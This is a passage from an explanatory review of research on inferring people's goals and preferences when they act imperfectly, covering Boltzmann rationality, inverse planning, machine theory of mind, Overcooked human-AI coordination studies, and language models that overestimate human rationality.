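A wrong β matters more when there is little data. Suppose one drink is worth 1 point more to him, either drink is equally likely to be the better one, his true β is 1, and the software sees only one choice. The log loss in the table is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the software assigns to the truth, averaged over the choices he might make. Lower is better.

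| Assumed β | Probability that he prefers the drink he chose | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.61 |
| 1 (correct) | 73% | 0.58 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.66 |
| 5 | 99% | 1.35 |

Doubling β does about three times as much damage as halving it. At β = 5, the software would have done better to ignore his choice. He picks the drink he likes less 27% of the time, and when he does, software that assumes he almost never makes a mistake becomes nearly certain of the wrong answer.

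Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar pattern in small grid worlds. They simulated demonstrators with four values of β, from almost random to almost perfect, and had their software assume each of the four values in turn. They compared the probability the software gave to the best action with the probability the demonstrator gave it. Underestimating β slightly seemed better than overestimating it. With few demonstrations, the software did best when it assumed that the demonstrator was less rational than they were.

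This was a side experiment with one method, and the simulated demonstrators all followed the Boltzmann formula, but the calculation above suggests that the result is not specific to their software. A slightly low β seems a sensible default for inferring rewards from a few demonstrations. When someone has a consistent bias, however, it only delays the wrong conclusion, as in the doughnut example.

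### When mistakes reveal more than good choices

A person who sometimes makes mistakes can be easier to learn from than a perfectly rational one. A perfectly rational person who prefers tea to coffee picks tea every time, whether she likes it slightly more or much more. If she instead chooses according to the Boltzmann formula, she picks tea more often the more she prefers it, so an observer can estimate the strength of her preference from how often she picks coffee.

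*Human irrationality* simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality in 20 small random worlds. The software inferring their wishes was given the exact kind and strength of each person's irrationality. With enough data, seven of the eight kinds had some setting that made a person's wishes easier to infer than a rational person's. The exception was the kind based on how people perceive gains and losses.

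One test used a simulated driver merging into traffic, with four possible sets of preferences. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whatever its preferences were, so watching it was almost useless for inferring them. The log loss was 1.383, compared with 1.386 for guessing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if it valued speed enough. Watching that driver cut the log loss to 0.690, about as much as ruling out two of the four possibilities.

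The benefit disappears if the software has the wrong model. When it assumed that short-sighted or otherwise biased people only made random mistakes, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour. In one case, a person walked to a small reward nearby because they hadn't looked far enough ahead to consider a larger one. The software inferred that the small reward was worth nearly as much as the larger one.

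Getting the type of bias right often helped, even when the strength was wrong. Software that confused one form of short-sightedness with another still did better than software that assumed mistakes were random. This is probably the paper's most practical finding, because a designer is more likely to know that people are short-sighted than how short-sighted they are. However, all the people were simulated, and real people have several biases at once.

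The paper also suggests training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task. This might be useful in a simulator, but it would be a bad way to teach a self-driving car to merge.

### Options the person never considered

Software can also be wrong about what the person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught their eye. They never noticed a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes they compared the two will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

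Freedman and colleagues simulated people choosing routes across grids with lava, and gave a robot a wrong list of the routes that each person could have chosen. They measured how much reward the robot lost compared with one that had the right list. If the robot's list contained all the person's options plus a better one, the average loss was 0.23. If it contained a better option but also left out some of the person's own, the average loss was 2.06. In at least half of the cases of each kind, the robot lost nothing, so the high average came from a few large losses, the worst of which was 24.7.

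A robot can get a person's preferences badly wrong when she has to choose between two bad routes. Suppose both are long and cross a lot of lava, and she takes the one with slightly less. The robot's list of her options leaves out the route she rejected and includes several short, safe ones that she couldn't take. Her choice is the worst on that list, so the robot infers that she prefers long routes with a lot of lava.

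If the person would choose the same route from either list, swapping the robot's list with the person's turns any loss into an equal gain. The expected loss across many random pairs of lists is therefore zero, but a particular robot with the wrong list can still do badly.

Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming that people had more options rather than fewer, since this makes the disasters rarer. That assumption would not have helped with the peanuts, because the robot's list already included both packets and the shopper had considered only one. Their other suggestion, that the robot should check its list with the person when a choice looks unrealistic, would help more, because the shopper could say that they hadn't seen the other packet.

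### Learning from several imperfect people

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) replaces the detailed model of people's mistakes with a limit on how far each demonstrator's behaviour might fall short of the best possible. Someone has to state this limit for each person. The method then keeps only the reward functions under which every demonstrator stays within their limit, so adding demonstrators can rule out reward functions but never restore them.

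We might assume that the man in the lift never loses more than half a point by his choice. The stairs can then be at most half a point better than the lift. This rules out the reversed reward in the table, under which he loses 2 points every free morning. It also rules out the version in which he gives in to comfort and loses 1 point. If that version is true, our limit was too strict.

A reward of zero for everything always passes, because it makes every behaviour equally good. Kim and colleagues avoid this by choosing, from the rewards that pass, the one that most favours the demonstrators over some behaviour known to be worse. This adds a second, mild assumption about people.

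They tested the method on a grid with 20 hidden shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one. With one demonstrator, the best behaviour under the true reward fell short by 0.389 under the inferred reward. With all 20, who together showed every shortcut, the gap was only 0.043. A maximum-entropy method barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550, because it treated the routes that demonstrators commonly took as the ones they wanted.

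In a similar test, a language model learned to judge answers to arithmetic problems. Each of five demonstrators could correctly use only one of five tools, such as addition or division. With one demonstrator, the model rated a perfect answer above a nearly perfect one in 64% of comparisons, and with all five this rose to 75%. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32%, below the 50% expected by chance.

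Both tests suit the method well, because the demonstrators lacked different pieces of knowledge and could fill each other's gaps. The method also needs someone to state the limits, and where nobody knows them, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking the results. People who share a bias would be harder to learn from. If everyone in the building takes the lift against their better judgement, an accurate limit has to be loose enough to allow for that, and watching more of them won't reveal that they would rather take the stairs.

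## Inferring the goals of people who plan badly

According to Armstrong and Mindermann, people share assumptions when they judge each other, and psychologists have tried to measure these assumptions. People seem to expect efficient behaviour from infancy onwards, but adults can also often tell what someone wanted after the plan has gone wrong, which software that assumes good planning often can't do.

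### How people read each other

Baker and colleagues summarise experiments by Gergely, Csibra and others, in which infants aged six to 12 months watched simple shapes move. If a shape had moved efficiently towards a goal, the infants expected it to keep doing so even when its surroundings changed. They could work out the surroundings, the movement or the goal from the other two. They may not need any idea of beliefs to do this. Liu and Spelke (2016) note that five-year-olds attribute beliefs and desires to people, and assume that people plan to get as much as they can of what they want. Liu and Spelke treat the origins of this ability in infancy as an open question.

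Baker and colleagues showed 16 adults animations of dots moving through a maze and told them that each dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of three marked goals. They stopped each animation partway and asked how likely each goal was. In a second experiment, people saw a longer stretch of the path and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. The table shows how closely four models matched the average judgements, where a correlation of 1 would be a perfect match.

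| What the model assumes | Judging as the alien moves | Judging afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| A fixed goal, perhaps with an errand on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| The goal is wherever the last step pointed | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The model in the last row does no planning and still scores 0.96, so a high correlation is weak evidence that people reason about plans. Better evidence comes from mazes with a gap in the wall. Some aliens went round the wall and then took steps that suited goals A and B equally well. People rated A nearly twice as likely as B, apparently because an alien heading for B would have used the gap. The last-step model gave the two goals about equal probability.

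Participants read that the aliens were intelligent, so the experiment doesn't show how rational people assume a stranger to be. In the second experiment, the researchers told participants that scientists weren't sure how the aliens decided where to go. The value of β that best matched people's judgements fell from 2 to 0.5 in the changing-goal model. Baker and colleagues think the new instructions may be one reason, though the task was also harder.

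People reason about others' choices in much the same way. *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017) gives the example of Alice, who chooses a boxed lunch with an eggplant sandwich and a cookie. If no other box has a cookie, she may have chosen it for the cookie without caring about the eggplant.

Their model adds up the values of the items in each option, then applies the Boltzmann formula with β = 1. Suppose every candy is worth either 1 or 2 points to someone, with a 40% chance of 2. If she takes candy X when nothing else is on offer, the chance that X is worth 2 to her stays at 40%. The chance rises to 51% if she picks X over one other candy, and to 56% if she picks it over two others.

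Jern and colleagues gave 85 students 47 cards, each showing a choice somebody had made. Half the students ranked choices between bags of candy by how strongly each suggested a liking for candy X. The model's ranking had a correlation of 0.98 with theirs, although the researchers had not fitted it to their answers. The other half ranked choices between sets of electric shocks by how well the person seemed to tolerate shock X, and the correlation was 0.90.

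The shock results are less convincing than they look because, for 21 of the 39 students in the final analysis, a single feature of the choice, such as the number of shocks the person accepted, predicted the ranking better than the model did. Many people may use a shortcut when every option is bad. In another experiment, Jern and colleagues found that observers did not expect others to choose perfectly, so people seem to assume that others make some mistakes.

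### When the plan fails

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) uses a maze game in which players can get stuck, which never happened to the aliens in Baker's mazes. The player tries to collect one of three gems, some of them behind locked doors, and each key works only once. In one game the player wants the blue gem, which is behind more than one door. The player walks past two keys it will need, uses its only key on the first door and can go no further.

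Most people would say the player wanted the blue gem and didn't think ahead. A model that assumes good planning can't easily infer this, because a good planner who wanted the blue gem wouldn't have opened that door.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the player's earlier moves make it 90% likely that they want the blue gem and 10% likely that they want the yellow one. The blue gem is worth 10 points, and the player loses them by wasting the key. At β = 2, the Boltzmann formula gives that mistake a probability of about 2 in a billion. If a player who wanted the yellow gem would open the door 1% of the time for no good reason, Bayes' rule makes yellow almost certain. An observer who thought that 20% of players would overlook the second door would instead raise the probability of blue to 99%.

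Zhi-Xuan and colleagues ran two older methods on the blue-gem game. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning calculates the best actions for every goal in advance, then uses the Boltzmann formula to score each step. It inferred that the goal was the red gem, partly because its version of the formula favours goals that take less time to reach. After the player wasted the key, no gem could be reached, so the method stopped updating. The other method compares the player's path with the shortest path to each gem. It had ruled out red, but when the plan failed it went back to rating all three gems equally likely.

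Bayesian IRL can also infer the wrong goal when a player turns back to fix a mistake. In another game, the player sets off for the blue gem without a necessary key, then goes back to get the key. Bayesian IRL continued to rate the yellow gem as the more likely goal for some time after the player turned back, because it treated the walk back as a series of random steps.

### A player who thinks a few steps ahead

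Zhi-Xuan and colleagues move the error from the steps to the planning. Their simulated player begins by drawing a random budget, which is the number of positions it may examine before it has to move. In the main tests the budget averages 38. The player then searches outwards from where it is, choosing which position to examine next with this formula:

P(examine a position) ∝ exp(−(steps to get there + estimated steps from there to the gem) ÷ γ)

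This is the Boltzmann formula again, applied to thinking instead of acting, and γ sets the amount of noise. At γ = 0.1, the value used in most of the tests, a position whose total is one step longer than another's is about 22,000 times less likely to be searched next. Much of the variation between players therefore comes from how long they search.

The estimate of the remaining steps ignores locked doors, so a position near the gem looks promising even if the player has no key for the last door. When the budget runs out, the player walks to the last position it examined and plans again from there. It also replans if something unexpected happens. A player with a small budget can easily waste a key this way even though it is trying to reach the blue gem.

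The observer works backwards from the player's steps to the goal. It keeps a set of guesses, each pairing a goal with a partial plan, and starts with 30, ten for each gem. After every step, it extends any plan that has run out, then gives more weight to the guesses that match what the player did. When a few guesses hold most of the weight, it drops the poor ones and copies the good ones. One version can also bring back a goal it had dropped, or redo a plan from the point where it stopped matching the player. The probability that the player wants the blue gem is the share of the weight held by guesses with that goal.

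The observer can then explain a walk back for a key with only one new plan, instead of a long run of random steps. The method also saves computation, because the observer only has to plan when a guessed plan runs out.

### Accuracy and speed

The next table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first when given three-quarters of a path, and its average computing time per step. The last column is for a version of Bayesian IRL that received all the test paths in advance, which would be impossible in live use.

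| Task | Goals | Limited planner | Bayesian IRL | Bayesian IRL given the paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi journeys | 3 | 67%, 2.6 s | 92%, 0.2 s | 86%, 0.1 s |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74%, 0.9 s | 33%, 154 s | 80%, 7 s |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 91%, 4.2 s | 56%, 64 s | 96%, 2.1 s |
| Attacks on computer servers | 20 | 87%, 28 s | 5%, 1,069 s | 100%, 6 s |

Bayesian IRL scored 33% with three gems and 5% with 20 attacks, the same as guessing. It failed because the puzzles were too large for it to find good actions in the computing time it had. So the table is good evidence that the limited planner is practical, but weak evidence that it describes people better. When Bayesian IRL received the paths in advance, it was more accurate than the limited planner in all four tasks by this stage. In the maze, the limited planner was more accurate after a quarter of the path, with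 74% against 44%.

The timings are only a rough guide, since the methods ran on different computers and in different programming languages. The number of positions each method examined is a fairer measure. In the maze, the limited planner examined about 2,100 positions and Bayesian IRL examined about 250,000.

The tests also favoured the limited planner, because the imperfect paths came from the same planning model that the observer assumed. To check whether this mattered, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested the method on five people, who each produced 30 paths. It ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the maze and 73% in the spelling task. These results are encouraging, but five people are too few to cover many ways of planning badly.

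### Do people make the same inferences?

In a pilot study, eight people guessed the player's goal in ten maze games, six of which included bad or failed plans. Their average judgements correlated at 0.89 with the limited planner's but only at 0.51 with those of Bayesian IRL, even when Bayesian IRL had seen the paths in advance.

*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger test and adds two kinds of mistake. The simulated player can take the wrong action by accident, such as dropping a block. In the spelling task, it can also confuse its goal with a similar one, as people do when they misspell a word.

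The analysis included judgements from 18 people in the maze task and 27 in the spelling task. The full model had the best overall fit in both tasks, correlating with the average judgements at 0.87 in the maze and 0.86 in spelling. In one maze game, the player wasted a key on the first door to the red gem. People recognised the goal as soon as the door opened, even though they could see that the player would never reach the gem. At that moment, the Boltzmann model lowered the probability it gave to red and shifted towards yellow, the only gem the player could still get without a key.

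In one spelling game, the player stacked "paer" before correcting it to "pear". People were already confident that the word was "pear" when they saw the misspelling. The Boltzmann model assigned a higher probability to "reap", because it takes fewer moves to spell from "paer".

Simpler models sometimes did as well or better. In the maze, models that accounted only for accidental steps slightly beat the full model on games where those were the only mistakes. The Boltzmann model also did well on bad plans in the spelling task, perhaps because the player had to undo only one or two moves. A short detour looks much the same whether someone slipped or planned badly. Alanqary and colleagues compare someone who goes back for their keys after one step out of the house with someone who gets as far as the bus stop first, and only the second has clearly planned badly.

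The researchers chose each model's settings to match people's judgements as closely as possible. In the maze, the best setting for the Boltzmann model was the most random one they tried. Even with near-random actions, the model represented bad planning poorly.

People may make these allowances unconsciously. When a game contained a mistake, 81% of participants noticed one in the maze and 70% in the spelling task, but they correctly identified accidental actions only 20% of the time.

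Both studies give the observer a fixed list of goals, so neither observer could infer that a person is walking to a café that isn't on the list. They also assume that the player has the same beliefs about the maze as the observer. By contrast, the simulated driver from Banerjee and colleagues can miss the ice but plans perfectly around whatever it has noticed, whereas a tired person may both miss things and plan badly.

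### Learning from a population of agents

A designer could let software learn from examples how people plan, rather than specifying it by hand. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, trained a neural network, ToMnet, to predict the behaviour of simulated agents in small grid mazes. One part of the network summarises an agent's behaviour in earlier mazes, another summarises its behaviour in the current one, and a third uses both summaries to predict what it will do next. The researchers built in no assumption that the agents had goals or planned sensibly.

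ToMnet learned to distinguish three kinds of agent: those that could not see the maze, those that could see it but had no memory, and those with both sight and memory. From an agent's behavior in a few past mazes, it could identify the agent's kind and predict its route. It also separated the agents without memory into two types, some following walls on the left and others on the right, a difference the researchers had not known about.

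To test it on false beliefs, they adapted a classic psychological task in which someone moves an object while its owner is away. An agent saw the blue object it wanted but had to visit another square first. When it got there, the objects in the maze sometimes swapped places. The agent could see only two squares in each direction, so if the blue object had been further away, the agent didn't see the swap and still went back to the old location.

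ToMnet received the whole maze as input, including the swap, and correctly predicted that the agent would go back. But it did not learn exactly how far the agent could see, and it overestimated how much distant swaps would affect the agent's behaviour. A version trained without swaps gave similar results.

Researchers disagree about how much the network understood. A replication in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) also predicted paths accurately, but it attributes this mainly to patterns in the training data, about 10% of which involved false beliefs, and not to any real representation of mental states. The version trained without swaps counts against the simplest form of this objection, since it had no false-belief examples to copy. But it could still have learned that agents respond only to what is near them, without learning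 anything about beliefs. That shortcut would work well in these mazes but fail to predict someone who had heard about a distant change from a friend.

ToMnet is more clearly weak at predicting kinds of agent missing from its training. Rabinowitz and colleagues tested this with agents that each chose among five actions at random, with their own fixed probabilities. Most agents in one population repeated a single action almost every time, while those in another were much more erratic. A network trained on one population made worse predictions about the other.

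The reason is easiest to see from the ideal calculation, which the network learned to approximate. If an agent has moved left once, the chance that it will move left next time is:

(1 + α) ÷ (1 + 5α)

Here α describes the population and is 0.01 for the repetitive agents and 3 for the erratic ones. The formula gives a 96% chance that a repetitive agent will go left again and a 25% chance that an erratic one will. A network trained only on repetitive agents would therefore predict with almost complete certainty that an erratic agent was about to go left again, when it usually wouldn't. Training on both populations largely solved the problem, because the network learned to account for either kind.

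The test used only random agents, so we don't know how a network trained on competent planners would handle an agent that wastes its keys, though there is little reason to expect it to do well. A designer who uses this approach has to include enough bad planners in the training data, but doesn't have to describe bad planning. *ToMCAT* (2025) extends the approach to teams, with a single model that predicts several types of teammate from different observers' viewpoints.

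### Letting a language model suggest the explanations

Other recent work returns to Bayes' rule and uses a language model to supply what a designer used to write by hand. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) have a language model propose what an agent might want or believe, and how likely each action would be in each case. An inverse-planning model then calculates the probabilities. On a task based on earlier inverse-planning studies, this method came close to the ideal answers. It did better than language models that worked alone or wrote out their reasoning first, even when it used a small language model.

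Earlier combinations of the two methods used one fixed set of mental states and worked only for a few specific problems. *AutoToM* (2025) can work with different sets that include goals, beliefs and what someone has seen, and can handle questions about what one person thinks another person thinks. The language model suggests possible values for each mental state, discards the implausible ones and estimates the probabilities that go into Bayes' rule. The 2026 construction robot described in the first section divides the work similarly, but it chooses targets from a list it already has.

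This could help with bad planners, because a language model can generate explanations that nobody thought to list, such as a player who wants the blue gem and has forgotten about the second door. But the language model also discards some explanations and estimates how likely each mistake is. If it gives forgetting the door a probability near zero, Bayes' rule will make that explanation as improbable as the Boltzmann model did.

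## Game partners trained to expect a perfect teammate

Most of the systems described so far watch people and try to predict or interpret them. An agent that works with someone also has to fit its actions around theirs. If it expects too much of that person, the two can fail at the task even though both want the same result.

Researchers often study this problem in a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a cooking video game. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps while the soup cooks, pour it into a dish and carry it to a serving hatch. Every soup earns the team 20 points. At each step a cook can move one square, stand still, or use whatever is in front of them. Both cooks are there to serve soup, so the agent doesn't have to infer a goal, but it does have to anticipate which job the other cook will do next and how quickly.

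*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced this version with five kitchens. In Cramped Room, the cooks easily bump into each other. In Coordination Ring, they get in each other's way unless they go round a narrow loop in the same direction. Forced Coordination puts them in separate rooms, so one has to pass onions and dishes to the other. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook is faster at a different job. In Counter Circuit, the best plan is to pass onions across a central counter.

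### Training with a copy

In *self-play*, an agent learns by playing many games with a copy of itself, and training makes the actions that earned points more likely. Self-play has helped produce programs that beat human experts at Go and StarCraft. In Overcooked it produces fast teams, but an agent's routines may work only with its copy.

Suppose both copies go clockwise round the ring early in training and deliver a soup. That makes them more likely to go clockwise again, and once both reliably do, either would lose points by trying the other direction, so they get almost no practice with a cook coming towards them. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, point out that competition keeps training varied, because each agent earns more by exploiting its opponent's weaknesses. Cooperating copies have no such reason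 to leave a routine that works.

Jha and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a game where two players have to reach different squares, one at the top and one at the bottom. One pair might learn that red goes up and blue goes down, while another learns the reverse. If the first pair's red player then plays with the second pair's blue player, both go up.

Coordination can also fail on timing, because people pause much more than a trained copy does. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021), Knott, Carroll and colleagues fitted a model to recordings of people playing, and it paused on about 60% of steps. At that rate, a five-step walk takes 12.5 steps on average. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) reports that 58% of the actions in the standard human recordings are "do nothing", and suggests that the game ran too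 fast for people to react. If so, some of the pausing comes from the game's speed.

### When the other player slips

Carroll and colleagues use a small example to explain why self-play works against human opponents but not with human teammates. The table gives the agent's points. The first and third rows use their numbers, and the other two are invented to complete the choice.

| Agent's choice | Other player acts perfectly | Other player slips |
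|---|---|---|
| Competition, route A | 3 | 7 |
| Competition, route B | 1 | 9 |
| Shared task, short route | 8 | 1 |
| Shared task, long route | 5 | 5 |

In the competition, an agent that expects a perfect opponent takes route A, which earns at least 3 points, and 7 if the opponent makes a mistake. It might have won more on route B. More generally, when one player's gain is the other's loss, an *equilibrium* strategy guarantees at least a certain average result, whatever mistakes the opponent makes.

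In the shared task, the short route depends on the partner taking the soup from the agent, while on the long route the agent carries it alone. An agent that expects a perfect partner takes the short route to get 8 points, but if the partner makes a mistake, the team gets 1.

If the partner does their part with probability *p*, the short route is worth 1 + 7*p* on average, which beats the long route only when *p* is above 4/7, or about 57%. Assuming that the other player is perfect therefore makes the agent reckless with a teammate, even though the same assumption makes it cautious with an opponent.

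### Agents and people in the same kitchen

Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing and trained a network on half of the recordings to copy what the players did in each situation. They then trained a new agent with this human model as its partner. A second model, trained on the other half, stood in for a person in tests.

Self-play agents did very well with their own copies but much worse with the stand-in, where they struggled even to match a network that imitated people. The agent trained with the human model did much better. In Asymmetric Advantages, for example, the self-play agent had learned to use only the top pot, so it waited for the person to deliver soup from that pot while the person filled the bottom one. The agent trained with the human model used both pots.

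The researchers then paired 60 people with one of three kinds of agent. In three of the five kitchens, the agent trained with the human model scored higher than both the self-play agent and one trained in a small group of agents. In the other two, it roughly matched whichever of them scored higher. The advantage was smaller than in simulation, perhaps because real people worked out what the agent was going to do and got out of its way.

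Before the analysis, Carroll and colleagues removed 41 games, about one in seven. In many of them, people did not try to cook and mostly watched the agent or obstructed it, apparently to see what would make it fail. With these games included, the advantage over self-play fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). The researchers had also dropped very low-scoring pairs from the recordings used to build the human model. Both decisions make sense in a study of cooperation, but they excluded many of the people with whom this approach would work worst. Someone who blocks the agent to see what happens is behaving atypically in the sense defined in the first section, because the designers gave players only the goal of making soup.

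### Clashing habits or unfamiliar kitchens

An agent may fail with a stranger because their routines conflict, or because the stranger leaves the kitchen in a state the agent has never seen. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these two causes in *OvercookedV2*. They trained ten agents by self-play, then ten more that started their practice games from positions saved from games the first ten had played with each other. Each agent in the second group still trained only with a copy of itself.

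| Kitchen | With its copy | With the other agents | With the other agents, after practice from saved positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 276 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 193 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 198 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 140 |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar positions cause most of the failures. The evidence is strong for Forced Coordination but weaker for the ring, where the retrained agents still scored 71 points more with their copies (269) than with the others. The test also favours the method, because the saved positions came from games with the agents used in the final test.

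Still, unfamiliar positions are clearly a large part of the problem. When people left plates on several counters in Cramped Room, the agents that Carroll and colleagues had published, including ones trained with the human model, sometimes stood in a corner or kept picking up and putting down the same onion. This slight untidiness was enough to stop them working, although they could still have done every step of the recipe.

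### Practice with bad cooks

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained an agent with partners of varied skill. They trained 32 partners separately by self-play and saved each one at three stages: before any training, at half its final score, and at the end of training. A new agent then learned to cook with all 96 saved versions, which no longer changed, so the agent had to adapt to them.

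In games with 114 people, this agent helped serve more soups than agents trained by self-play, with a group of other agents, or with a model that imitated human players. People also preferred it, though their preference over the agent trained with the imitation model was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047). That model had learned from very few recordings of human play, so the result doesn't show that human data is useless.

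When Strouse and colleagues left the less skilled partners out of training and used only fully trained ones, the number of soups the agent delivered with a simulated human fell from 10.6 to 4.7. With an untrained partner, it fell from 8.6 to 1.0. An agent trained only with experts presumably waits for help that less skilled partners don't give.

Jha and colleagues varied the kitchen instead of the partner. Their agent trained by self-play in a huge range of randomly generated kitchens, then played with 80 people in two kitchens it had never seen. It scored higher than the agent trained by Strouse's method, but lower than one called E3T, which had practised in the test kitchens with a partner that sometimes acted at random. People still rated Jha's agent as a better partner than E3T, and it collided with them less often. Jha and colleagues suggest that adapting to people may have lowered its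 score, because an agent that follows someone's lead also follows their bad plans.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, trained an agent with varied partners in varied kitchens. They also trained it to predict what the kitchen would look like one step later, which it can only do well by anticipating the partner's move. In tests with 73 people, their method scored highest of six, and people rated it the most adaptable. E3T was not among the six, so we don't know whether it would score higher with people than this method.

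People still tend to be harder to coordinate with than other agents are. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) tested agents trained with a range of deliberately imperfect partners. Scores with the 40 human players were generally lower than scores between agents, which the paper attributes to differences in the players' experience.

A good team score can also hide who is adapting. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), people playing with an AI tended to take over the deliveries and leave the onions to it, with no visible change in the team's score.

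### Partners who are slow, idle or change their plans

Current agents can adjust to a partner's general skill. In one situation on the ring, Zhang's agent is holding an onion, the upper pot has two onions, and the nearer pot on the right has one. With a well-trained partner, the agent tends to use the nearer pot and rely on the partner to add the third onion. With a less-trained partner, it tends to go to the upper pot and complete a soup itself. Here the agent chooses between the short and long routes using evidence about its partner.

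The agent's estimates of people's skill loosely matched the experience they reported. But Zhang and colleagues found that the agent represents broad skill, not what a particular partner intends to do. An expert who has stopped to read a message might therefore look like a beginner. The mistake would be useful while the expert was reading, since the agent would do more of the work, but the agent would need to detect when the expert started playing again.

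The evidence on idle partners is less encouraging, though it is older. Knott and colleagues wrote tests in which the partner stands still, acts at random or needs the agent to move out of the way. None of their trained agents scored above 65%. Starting training from positions in human games generally improved the test results but left the average score in ordinary play unchanged or lower. As with path prediction, the average score was a poor guide to how the software would handle unusual people.

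A hand-written planner, which listed the jobs to be done and worked out how to do them, passed 75% of the tests with idle or random partners and a higher share of the rest. It barely used its memory of what the partner had done, but it could work out a sensible next job in almost any kitchen. Explicit planning towards a goal can therefore make an agent more robust, provided it doesn't also assume its partner will plan perfectly.

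*Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) describes an agent that estimates which of several strategies its partner is following. In one test, a simulated partner with a different strategy took over halfway through a game. A version of the agent with no way to revise its estimate had put so much weight on the first strategy that it never recovered, and its score dropped. To adapt to such changes, the full version shares some weight among the strategies during play, much as the drone's software mixed its starting belief back in.

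*Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) builds such changes into training. In half the games, a new partner takes over partway through and is good at whatever the first was bad at. Both experiments use an abrupt switch between simulated partners, which is probably easier to detect than a person gradually losing interest.

### What the kitchens leave out

Zhang and colleagues count over 700 papers on cooperating with unfamiliar partners in Overcooked, so the game's weaknesses as a test affect a whole field. Gessler and colleagues argue that it is a poor test of coordination. In two of the five kitchens, self-play agents have almost no trouble working with unfamiliar partners, and both cooks can see everything, so neither has to tell the other anything. *ZSC-Eval* (2023) similarly found that training methods differed more clearly in new kitchens that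 required more frequent interaction.

Gessler and colleagues built harder kitchens in which the cooks see only nearby squares and sometimes only one of them can see which soup to make. Self-play agents scored roughly 150 to 190 with their training partners but averaged between −81 and 40 with strangers, because the new kitchens deduct points for mistakes. Agents trained by Strouse's method, but with a fairly small set of partners, averaged between 1 and 46 with strangers, and no method solved the new kitchens.

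Even these kitchens cover only some of the ways people depart from a goal-directed model. The original game tests slowness and poor planning fairly well. It barely tests false beliefs, because players can see the whole kitchen, and it doesn't test other goals, because everyone is assigned to make soup. The harder version hides some information from players, but its published tests paired agents with other agents rather than with people.

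The people in the studies by Strouse, Jha and Zhang were also paid volunteers who played for about half an hour, and those in Strouse's study earned 10 cents per soup. Some of them no doubt lost concentration, but nobody recorded when. Researchers could easily test inattention directly by sending players a text message halfway through a game and measuring how long the agent takes to take over their share of the cooking and how long it takes to give it back.

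## Language models that expect people to be too rational

A language model learns about human behaviour by learning to continue text, without being given a reward function for people or a value of β. Researchers now use language models to predict what people will choose, and companies use them to simulate customers when testing software. In several tests of these models, they treated people as better at calculating and less prone to mistakes than they are.

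### Predicting how people gamble

Suppose one machine pays $5 for certain, and another pays $12 half the time and nothing otherwise. The second machine's *expected value*, its average payoff weighted by probability, is $6. Someone who maximises expected value always picks the second machine, but many people would rather have the $5.

In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) took 9,831 problems like this from a large collection of real choices. At least 15 people had answered each problem. They asked five language models which machine a person would choose, and the models either answered at once or reasoned step by step first. The table shows how closely the models' predictions matched people's choices, and how closely they matched the choice with the highest expected value, where 1 is a perfect match.

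| Model | People, at once | People, after reasoning | Expected value, at once | Expected value, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Not tested | 0.58 | Not tested | 0.76 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.94 |

After reasoning, GPT-4o predicted that people would hardly ever depart from expected value, but people's own choices matched it at only 0.48. When the models answered immediately, their answers weren't especially rational. GPT-4 Turbo's quick answers best fit a theory in which people are roughly rational most of the time and otherwise ignore the probabilities completely.

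Reasoning improved the models' correlation with people's choices but also made the models overconfident. After reasoning, a model gave the same answer every time, in effect predicting that everyone would choose the same machine. If 65% of people take the $5, predicting that everyone will is right about the majority but off by 35 percentage points. With reasoning, GPT-4 Turbo's average squared error rose from 0.14 to 0.16.

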